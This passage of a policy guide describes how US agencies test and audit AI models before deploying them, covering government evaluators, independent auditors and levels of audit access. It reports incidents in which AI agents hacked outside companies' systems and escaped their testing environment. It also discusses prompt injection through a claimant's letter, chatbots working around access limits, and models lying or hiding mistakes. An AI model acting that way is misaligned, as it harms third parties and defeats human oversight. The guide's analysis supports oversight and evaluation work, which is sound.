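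The mix of offices is sensible because a computer scientist may not recognize an unlawful recommendation. The AI Safety Team's duties could conflict, though, because GSA also expects the team to find uses for AI and encourage its adoption. The people who assess a tool's risks may therefore be the ones who proposed it. By October 2026 GSA had renamed its bodies to use "SI", short for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. GSA's *SI governance* lists an SI Governance Board and an SI Oversight Committee that develops a "risk rubric".

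GSA approves "families" of models. At the time of the interview, it planned to evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and then ask the board about both. The practical case for this is strong, because developers release new versions so often that a board reviewing each one separately would always be behind. But models with similar names can differ in size, training and how readily they refuse requests, so the reliability of the approval depends on how the family is defined. A cautious tester would run at least a short version of every test on each new model in a family.

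Whoever makes the decision should attach written conditions to it. For the benefits office, the record might name the exact model version and system prompt, list the failures that the testers found, and limit the chatbot to new claims in English. It might also bar the chatbot from editing the case database and require caseworkers to record their own view before they see the recommendation. The record should specify when the approval ends. For example, an official could promise to stop using the chatbot if more than 1 per cent of a monthly sample were wrongful refusals. Without a written limit, staff who notice a rise in errors have to persuade others that it matters.

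GSA now presents its testing as a reason to pay for USAi, which was free until September 2026. Ryan Palmer, who leads its AI architecture, said in FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) that GSA handles the "boring" work of buying and testing so that agency teams can "just rapidly turn the key". Palmer also argued that AI can advance so quickly that a long trial is pointless by the time it ends.

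Palmer is right that forty agencies should not each check whether the same model writes hate speech. Using the model without further testing is also reasonable when staff are only exploring, but not for decisions about benefits. The argument against lengthy trials is weaker than it looks because, although a model may be out of date in six months, the office can reuse the 500 cases and agreed answers to test the next one in an afternoon.

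### The minimum practices for high-impact AI

Vought sets seven minimum practices for high-impact uses. The right-hand column below suggests how the benefits office might follow them.

| Practice | What the agency must do | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run tests that reflect real-world results and plan how to reduce the risks | Try the chatbot on closed cases, including some with forged documents |
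| Impact assessment | Complete it before deployment and update it periodically | Compare the chatbot's errors with those of unaided caseworkers |
| Ongoing monitoring | Test and review the system periodically, and look for changes in the AI, its data or its setting | Have caseworkers decide 100 random claims a month without the chatbot |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret this particular system and manage its risks | Show caseworkers real examples of bad recommendations |
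| Human oversight | Provide oversight that suits the use, with a fail-safe where practicable | Make it impossible for the chatbot to issue a refusal |
| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | Give appeals to someone who has not seen the recommendation |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | Print a phone number on every decision letter |

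Phrases such as "where appropriate" give agencies some freedom, but the duties to test and to write an impact assessment have no such qualifiers. An agency that wants to skip one of the seven practices needs a waiver from its chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision. The officer must find in writing, after assessing the risks of that system, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must confirm each waiver every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days of granting or revoking it. The agency must also publish a summary of its waivers with the reasons, or state publicly that it has no active waivers.

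Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact uses followed the seven practices. After that date, an agency must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. There was no public finding on which agencies had met the deadline. Agencies keep their own documentation and must show it to the budget office if asked, in a periodic review or at any other time. Outsiders have to judge compliance from each agency's annual list of AI uses and its published waivers, and the Pentagon does not have to list its individual uses.

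GSA, which sells AI testing to the rest of the government, seems to have found the compliance timetable tight itself. In its September 2025 plan, GSA wrote that it intended to issue a new AI directive by 29 December and was still evaluating tools for monitoring generative AI continuously. The updated directive, GSA (2026), was signed on 11 March, just over three weeks before agencies had to comply. This doesn't show that GSA broke the rules, since it may have had few high-impact uses of generative AI to monitor.

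The minimum practices have outlasted a change of president. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump administrations' memoranda to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. That work led to the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which directly informed the first memorandum. An agency's audits are therefore likely to remain useful after the next election if they are built around testing, monitoring and appeals.

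### GSA's partnership with CAISI

On 18 March 2026 GSA brought in CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes a plan to develop methods for measuring how models perform in the real work of USAi's users, before and after deployment. According to GSA, CAISI would supply software and advice, help choose and interpret benchmarks, and assist with hands-on tests. The two bodies also promised guidelines and checklists that other agencies could use.

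These would help because the benefits office knows its claims but may employ nobody who has designed a model evaluation, and CAISI's staff, who know how to measure models, have never decided a claim. A checklist covering how many cases to test, how to keep them secret from the vendor and how to report uncertainty would be more useful to the office than another benchmark score.

The partnership between GSA and NIST has produced few public results so far. When it began, GSA did not respond to questions about its current tests, its scoring rubric or whether it would publish the assessments, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. The promised guidelines and checklists do not appear to be public. The company Scale published a benchmark for agencies in October 2026, but under a separate partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first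 AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a way to judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November carried by ABC News, found that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It may still be helping GSA privately. But an agency outside USAi can't learn much from tests whose questions and pass marks it has never seen, and the public can't tell whether GSA has ever rejected a model because of them.

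### The Pentagon's framework

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write its own rules for assessing models. The text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The act took effect on 18 December 2025 and set these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the Pentagon must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up a team under its chief digital and AI officer |
| 1 January 2027 | Chosen organizations to lead on AI in each area of work |
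| 1 June 2027 | Finished the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessed all its major AI systems |

The framework is not overdue, but it is unlikely to be finished before the middle of 2027. The Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of completing each step, but the law does not require it to tell the public.

The framework has to set performance standards, test procedures, and requirements for documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team also has to assess riskier uses in more depth, much as Vought does for civilian agencies. Vought's practices also apply to the Pentagon's ordinary office systems, so a military personnel office that used AI to rank candidates for promotion might have to satisfy both sets of rules.

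The definition of a "major" system leaves a large gap. The system must support military operations or other Pentagon functions, be connected to an information system whose failure would do serious harm, and have at least 500 users a year. The number of users is a poor measure of how much harm a single error can do, though it is a reasonable measure of how far an error in office software will spread. A tool that helped 60 analysts choose targets would have too few users to qualify, although its mistakes could kill people. Section 1533 does not require the Pentagon to assess such a tool, though the Pentagon could still do so and its other rules on weapons might require it.

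Intelligence agencies are exempt from Vought's minimum practices, but the same act gives them other duties. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that each agency must track the efficacy, safety and fairness of its AI systems, and that the intelligence community must set testing standards for common uses based on the risk of each use.

Congress may soon add to the Pentagon's task, as the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence act includes a section called "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework". The Pentagon could save time under Section 1533, which already requires its framework to include procedures for using other agencies' assessments. For example, it could accept GSA's finding that a model resists hostile system prompts and focus its own testing on military tasks. To do that responsibly, its assessors would need to see GSA's questions,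 the conditions of each test and the failures, as well as the final decision.

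## What does government testing before public release add?

Other government testers may already have examined a new model by the time GSA or a benefits office tries it. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that is helping GSA with its methods, tests models before public release. Since June 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects classified networks, has had a leading role in a second programme. These testers check whether a model could endanger national security, for example by helping someone break into a power company's computers, rather than whether it can do a particular office job.

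A model's security risks do not show how well it will do an agency's work. A model good enough at finding software flaws to be dangerous may also draft excellent benefit letters, and a much weaker model could pose no threat to a power grid but still give claimants the wrong appeal deadline. A model that has completed testing is therefore not yet approved for any government use. The agency still needs secure hosting, an authorization to operate (ATO) and its own audit.

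Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes a plan the administration was considering in early May that would have required the Pentagon to test the models that federal, state and local governments deploy. The order President Trump signed a month later contains no such requirement.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI depends on developers for access to their models. It signed its first formal agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include the other frontier developers.

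CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that they build on earlier partnerships that CAISI and the developers had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directions. A spokesperson told Axios for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that those earlier partnerships, with Anthropic and OpenAI, continued on the updated terms.

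By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not yet released. The figure is hard to interpret because it could include several tests of one model, and NIST did not say how many models were tested, how long the tests lasted or how often they found a serious problem. NIST says the purposes of the agreements include "driving voluntary product improvements" and giving the government a clear picture of what AI can do. A developer that receives a worrying result can fix the problem, but NIST mentions no duty to do so.

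Experts from other parts of government join the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce's original members came from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI needs these experts because a specialist in measuring models may know very little about nuclear material or viruses. Some of the questions may also be secret, and the May agreements allow testing in classified settings.

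The arrangement has a weak legal basis. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that Congress has not written the centre's current responsibilities into law, so a commerce secretary who lost interest could drop them.

### Why testers ask for weaker safeguards

Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced or no safeguards. Dangerous abilities are hard to measure any other way. If a tester asks the ordinary version how to shut down a hospital's network and it refuses, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered without its safeguards.

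Suppose a tester gives the same 100 hacking tasks to the ordinary version of a model and to a version stripped of its safeguards. The ordinary version refuses 95 and completes 2, while the stripped version completes 60. The tester now knows that the safeguards are blocking substantial hacking ability, and that anyone who bypasses them gains a great deal. If the stripped version had also completed only 2, weak safeguards would matter much less, at least for hacking.

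Users find wordings that get past a model's safeguards, and a thief who stole a copy of the model could train it to stop refusing, so national security testers have good reason to plan for those cases. A benefits office has more use for results from the version its caseworkers will use. If the office learned only that its model had completed 60 of 100 hacking tasks, it could badly misjudge the risk of an ordinary caseworker misusing it.

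Such tests also need strong isolation. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) summarizes accidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026. Some of Anthropic's models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

### What a published test looks like

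Very few results from government tests of American models are public. One early exception is a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American and British institutes published in November 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's reference page *US AISI*. Britain's institute, now the AI Security Institute, is CAISI's closest foreign counterpart.

CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. It published evaluations of models from DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, and reported significant security vulnerabilities. DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to download, so CAISI could test them without an agreement, but it did so after their release.

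DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that the company Scale developed with the centre, is an example of a national security test. It has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are ambiguous, because the same procedure could produce a useful material or a dangerous one. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to spot.

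Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on the benchmark and gave the results to FedScoop. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best scored about 67 per cent. With 600 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that top score is about 63 to 71 per cent, so sampling error does not explain the gap between the best models and the typical ones.

A model that answers more of these questions correctly could also be more help to a poisoner, so a high score is less clearly good than in GSA's performance tests. Scale therefore also looked at which questions the models answered and which they refused. The models' ratings of how serious a question was differed significantly from the experts', and even when they identified a possible dual use, they usually answered anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk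 was high and the benefit low, but the team found no such pattern.

This is useful evidence about judgement, but it doesn't measure how much closer a beginner would get to making a weapon. Someone with a correct written answer still has to obtain the ingredients and carry out the work. The result is also of little use to most agencies in choosing a model, since benefits caseworkers, for example, have no reason to ask about chemical synthesis.

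### Executive Order 14409

The second testing programme is about hacking. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. According to the newsletter article *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the company had shared the model with 50 organizations so they could find and patch weaknesses in their software. The White House opposed a plan to share it with 70 more, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power.

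On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cyber security agency, 60 days to create classified benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework under which developers could bring their models to the government.

The process has roughly four steps:

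1. The agencies build the benchmarks and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer with a model in progress can ask the government whether it meets that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon.
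3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cyber security, insider threats and intellectual property apply to that access.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get the model early, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

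Under the order, the 30-day window for government access runs before release to trusted partners, although Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes it as running before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to 20 banks on 1 June and to everyone else on 1 August, the government's access would begin on 2 May at the earliest, three months before the public launch. The order doesn't specify the timing for a developer that releases a model directly to the public without going through trusted partners first.

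The threshold also depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but gave unusually good advice on growing viruses would not be covered, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. Because the benchmarks are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, as the law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients.

The "covered" label roughly means that a model is very good at hacking, which can be useful for defence. An agency might misread it as a danger warning or a seal of approval. In the same order, Trump told the homeland security secretary to help agencies, local authorities and organizations such as rural hospitals get cyber security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order does not exempt those agencies from any of their usual checks. Three days later, in a separate memorandum on national security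 uses, Trump told agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable.

### How voluntary is it?

The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can release its model without taking part. The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem.

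But the government has other powers. In June it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which Forlini describes as effectively taking them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they became available again. It also worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on 9 July. After seeing what happened to Anthropic's models, a competitor may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary test. Ropes & Gray expected milder pressure, with broad participation turning a voluntary scheme into the standard that everyone has to meet.

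The agencies may also lack the capacity to carry out the tests. The order provides no new money, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and proposed taking another $700 million from its budget. This probably makes the programme more dependent on the NSA, which already has the decisive role because its director makes the designation.

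### The August framework

A White House official told Axios that the agencies had met their deadline of 1 August, but would not describe the framework's contents or say when companies would start using it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington on 4 August to discuss it. Axios reported that day that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). It was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

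The order classified the benchmarks but not the framework, though it did not require the administration to publish the framework. The framework covers matters such as how a developer applies, what the government may do with a model and who gets early access. Officials could presumably have described much of this without revealing any test questions.

In late August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA was taking a key role in the programme and that its deputy director had not said which companies were participating. By 3 September, federal agencies had been sued over the matter. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covers the suit and the objections of Protect Democracy, an advocacy group. A week later, the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White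 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Trump then added another voluntary scheme, under which the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment on 29 September to keep their models under control and bring in external auditors. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. In November the administration still had not explained how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News.

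### Has CAISI stopped publishing?

On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the order into effect. The order itself did not require CAISI to stop publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the report and describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

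The report prompted Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, to write to two White House officials on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and he cited the DeepSeek evaluations as an example of CAISI warning American businesses about unsafe products.

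The letter shows that a senator was concerned, but not that the instruction existed. The Associated Press found in November that the centre had stopped publishing, which is better evidence. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the centre's AI safety reports had stopped.

The centre evidently still publishes guidance, and it may still report on Chinese models. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do alone. NIST has also posted an item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. The centre appears to have stopped publishing only its findings on particular American models, the ones US agencies are most likely to buy.

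The centre has also had an unsettled year. One director lasted only days in April. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that the next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The official reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. The move could give the centre more influence, but critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or tone down its findings to suit the industry.

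### Secret results and the agencies that buy models

The administration has not publicly explained why it keeps the framework private, but there are reasonable arguments for keeping some of it secret. Max Fenkell, who handles government relations at Scale, cited the risk of overfitting as the reason to keep DualChem's questions private. Detailed hacking results might also show criminals which attacks work and foreign governments which weaknesses the NSA knows about. Developers are more likely to hand over an unreleased model, especially one without safeguards, if they trust the government to protect their trade secrets.

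Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public can't judge whether the benchmarks are good or relevant if it sees neither the tests nor the results.

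Agencies that buy models have the same difficulty. Suppose the benefits office is choosing between two chatbots, and government testers have found that one tends to work around its access limits. The office would want to know this before connecting that chatbot to the case database. The order provides for sharing assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not mention agencies that might buy the models. If the result were classified, a purchasing official without a security clearance could not read it. A salesperson could still truthfully tell the office that the government had tested the product, even if the office could not see the results.

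There are strong reasons to keep test questions and unfixed flaws secret, but much weaker ones to withhold basic facts, such as which version the testers examined, when, whether it had safeguards, and whether any serious problem was still open when they finished. Scale kept DualChem's questions private but published its scores. Anthropic itself announced Mythos's hacking abilities, even though publicizing such abilities might attract thieves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes outside assessors and published criteria for trusted partners.

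For now, an agency should give a completed pre-release test very little weight in its own audit unless it can find out at least those basic facts. It can ask the developer or, through its own security staff, CAISI. If neither will answer, the office can still use its 500 closed cases and test for itself whether the chatbot follows an instruction hidden in a claimant's letter.

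## How independent are the auditors, and how much can they see?

An agency that can't see the results of government testing may still receive an audit report from the developer. How much the agency should rely on that report depends on whether the auditor was free to publish bad news and how much of the company it could examine. Auditors have difficulty getting both that freedom and that access, because nobody can look inside a closed frontier model without the developer's permission.

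### The parts of independence

An auditor may take no money from a developer and still need its consent to publish. So "independent" is too vague a word to be much use to a buyer, who needs to know who chose the auditor, who paid, who set the criteria, who controlled publication and who can act on the result. These are the usual answers in the United States:

| | Developer's internal auditors | Paid outside assessors | Government evaluators | Nonprofit evaluators |
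|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Usually the developer | Government, though a developer can decline a voluntary test | Developer, by granting access |
| Who pays | Developer | Usually the developer | Taxpayers | Mostly donors |
| Who sets the criteria | Developer | A certification scheme or the contract | The testing agency | Mostly the evaluator, within an agreed scope |
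| Who controls publication | Developer | Depends on the contract | The administration | Evaluator, often subject to redactions by the developer |
| Who can act on a bad result | Developer | Developer, and any agency that requires the assessment | Developer, and any part of government that learns of the result | Developer, and the public if the result comes out |

Internal auditors are the least independent and know the most. They can read the files, question the engineers and get a fault fixed before release, but their employer decides whether to delay the launch.

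Paid outside assessors have a different problem: they want the developer to hire them again. FedRAMP assessors have the same problem, but FedRAMP at least writes the requirements and makes its own assessment. Model audits have no such scheme yet. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first "embedded" evaluator, meaning an outsider who works inside the company. According to an earlier report linked in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic is paying Faculty and said in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way.

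Government evaluators don't depend on developers for their income, but they do have political superiors. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This is a reason to worry that findings could be changed if they would embarrass the administration, though it doesn't show that any have been.

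The best-known nonprofit evaluator is METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies or from donors who work at the frontier ones, but it does use a large amount of free model time from the developers. Some of its income comes from Britain's AI Security Institute and from a contract with the European AI Office. Donor funding can also raise suspicion. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI.

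METR's greater weakness is that it depends on companies for access. In a note to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that this affected its judgement calls. For example, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

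Still, METR does publish criticism. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. METR could publish that disagreement but could not make Anthropic act on it. A benefits office has more power in one respect, since it can refuse to buy the model.

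### What each level of access can verify

Evaluators call access "black-box" if they can only send a model questions and read its answers. "White-box" access adds the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) and its activations (the intermediate results it computes while producing an answer). "Grey-box" access is anything in between. An auditor may also want to see the training data and internal documents, and to talk to staff.

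In this table, the claim that each level of access can't verify becomes verifiable with the next:

| What the auditor can use | A claim this can verify | A claim this can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The chatbot refused 200 requests for abusive text | The model would refuse them without its filters |
| A programming connection, with filters that the auditor can switch off | The model would refuse them without its filters | The model in service is the one the auditor tested |
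| Some internals, such as word probabilities, and samples of logs | The model in service is the one the auditor tested | A little extra training would not remove the refusals |
| All the model's internals, and permission to retrain a copy | A little extra training would not remove the refusals | The agency's test cases were not in the training data |
| Training data and records | The agency's test cases were not in the training data | Managers delay a release if the safety team objects |
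| Staff and records of decisions | Managers delay a release if the safety team objects | The company has no undisclosed model |

Auditors can verify a company's claims only to a degree. They can use training records to rule out a leak of test cases into the training data only if the records are complete, and staff may describe how a release should work instead of how the last one worked. To check for an undisclosed model, an auditor would have to account for the company's computing hardware and what it was running.

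Auditors cannot find some faults by testing a company's public products, because the faults are in internal systems that customers never use. In March 2026, for example, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the internal systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

How much auditors can see depends on their time as well as their depth of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and colleagues) classifies access by how much of the model evaluators see, what training data and safety information they receive, and how long they have. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the source of this summary, also describes a case in which almost every kind of access was limited. After OpenAI's agents broke into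 Hugging Face, the only outside investigation was by three METR researchers, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit needs to know how much the auditor checked and how much they took the company's word for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this. Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would presumably benefit if governments demanded more audits. The scale is still useful because it specifies what each kind of audit would miss.

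At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, the auditor spends a few weeks, or at most a few months, on one system. They test several versions through an API, with the safety filters on and off, read some internal documents and interview a few key staff. This can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests detect, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. But the reader still has to trust most of what the company says about its training methods and its other systems. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, which is much weaker than concluding that it can't.

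An AAL-2 audit provides moderate assurance. It lasts months and covers the company's practices as well as its systems. Auditors see some of the model's internals, samples of its training and testing logs, and records of how the company used its computers. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model in service is the one they examined. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. The reader still has to trust that the unsampled material resembles the samples and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditors.

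At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, auditors stay for years, with full access to every model and the authority to examine any decision. They would detect most concealment, including an undisclosed major training run. The audit still relies on the monitoring equipment being trustworthy and at least one auditor being honest and competent. At this level, someone other than the company must pay the auditors.

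Brundage and colleagues compare **AAL-4 (very high assurance)** to the verification of arms control treaties. To catch a company that is doing its best to cheat, several independently selected teams make unannounced inspections, use tamper-evident records and destroy samples of hardware to look for interference. The reader has to trust only that nobody has invented a wholly new method of evasion or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

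Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

Much of what developers call independent review provides less than this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the argument was coherent, but they couldn't establish from the document alone that its facts were true. METR's newer arrangement with Anthropic gives it much more access. According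 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff now have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic. That might support an AAL-2 audit if they can also sample the logs and interview whomever they choose.

A high level of assurance about a company can still mislead an agency. Developers run many models at once, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a version made for one customer, such as a government agency, may have different guardrails. The benefits office should first find out whether the auditors examined the version running on its own cloud. Even if they did, an AAL-4 audit of the developer would probably not examine any benefit letters.

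### How much access is enough?

Auditors tend to ask for as much access as possible, and companies resist to protect trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, tried to measure how much auditors gain from more access. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor, and varied how much of the target model it could see, how many queries it could make and, as a proxy for computing power, how large the probe was. They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

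The first task was for a probe to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different amounts of bias. If a model approved 60 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other, the correct estimate was 0.10. For probes of a reasonable size, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because bias of this kind is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which anyone with enough outputs can calculate.

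In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to spot the swaps. Goyal and colleagues measured the chance that the probe would rate a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. With only the model's final predictions, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries it made. Access to the model's raw score raised the probe's result by 0.08 on average, and access to its internal layers raised it by about another 0.11.

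For the third task, the probe had to detect lies by four openly available language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Access to the internal layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with access to one layer scored 0.92 after training on 100 transcripts, while one with no access to internal layers scored 0.90 even after training on 3,000. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98.

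The probe got those high lie-detection scores on the same type of lie it was trained on. On new types, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one type, in which a model under pressure answers differently than usual, the probe did no better than guessing for two of the language models. More access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probe had learned the quirks of its training examples.

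The study has other limits. The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, and the main charts show the best of the 64 runs, whereas a real auditor may get only one attempt. The exact figures won't carry over to a frontier model, but the access an auditor needs will probably still depend on the claim being checked.

The benefits office can test for bias by changing the names in case files. For this test, running many cases matters more than seeing the model's internals, so if a vendor refuses to reveal them, the office can ask for a larger allowance of queries instead. The second task gives the office another reason to send the questions itself rather than let the vendor run the test, because the office might not be able to tell from the answers alone whether they had been swapped.

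### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

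The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One of the sources told Reuters that the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring embedded evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. The fear is reasonable, since a training method can be worth a lot of money. But staff may be less frank with an evaluator if a colleague is watching, and an evaluator who can work for only one company at a time depends more on that company and can't easily compare it with others.

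Redactions are harder to settle because, as another person told Reuters, the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new training method made a model better at hiding its mistakes. If the company redacts the description of the method, readers learn that this model has a problem but not whether the next model is likely to have it.

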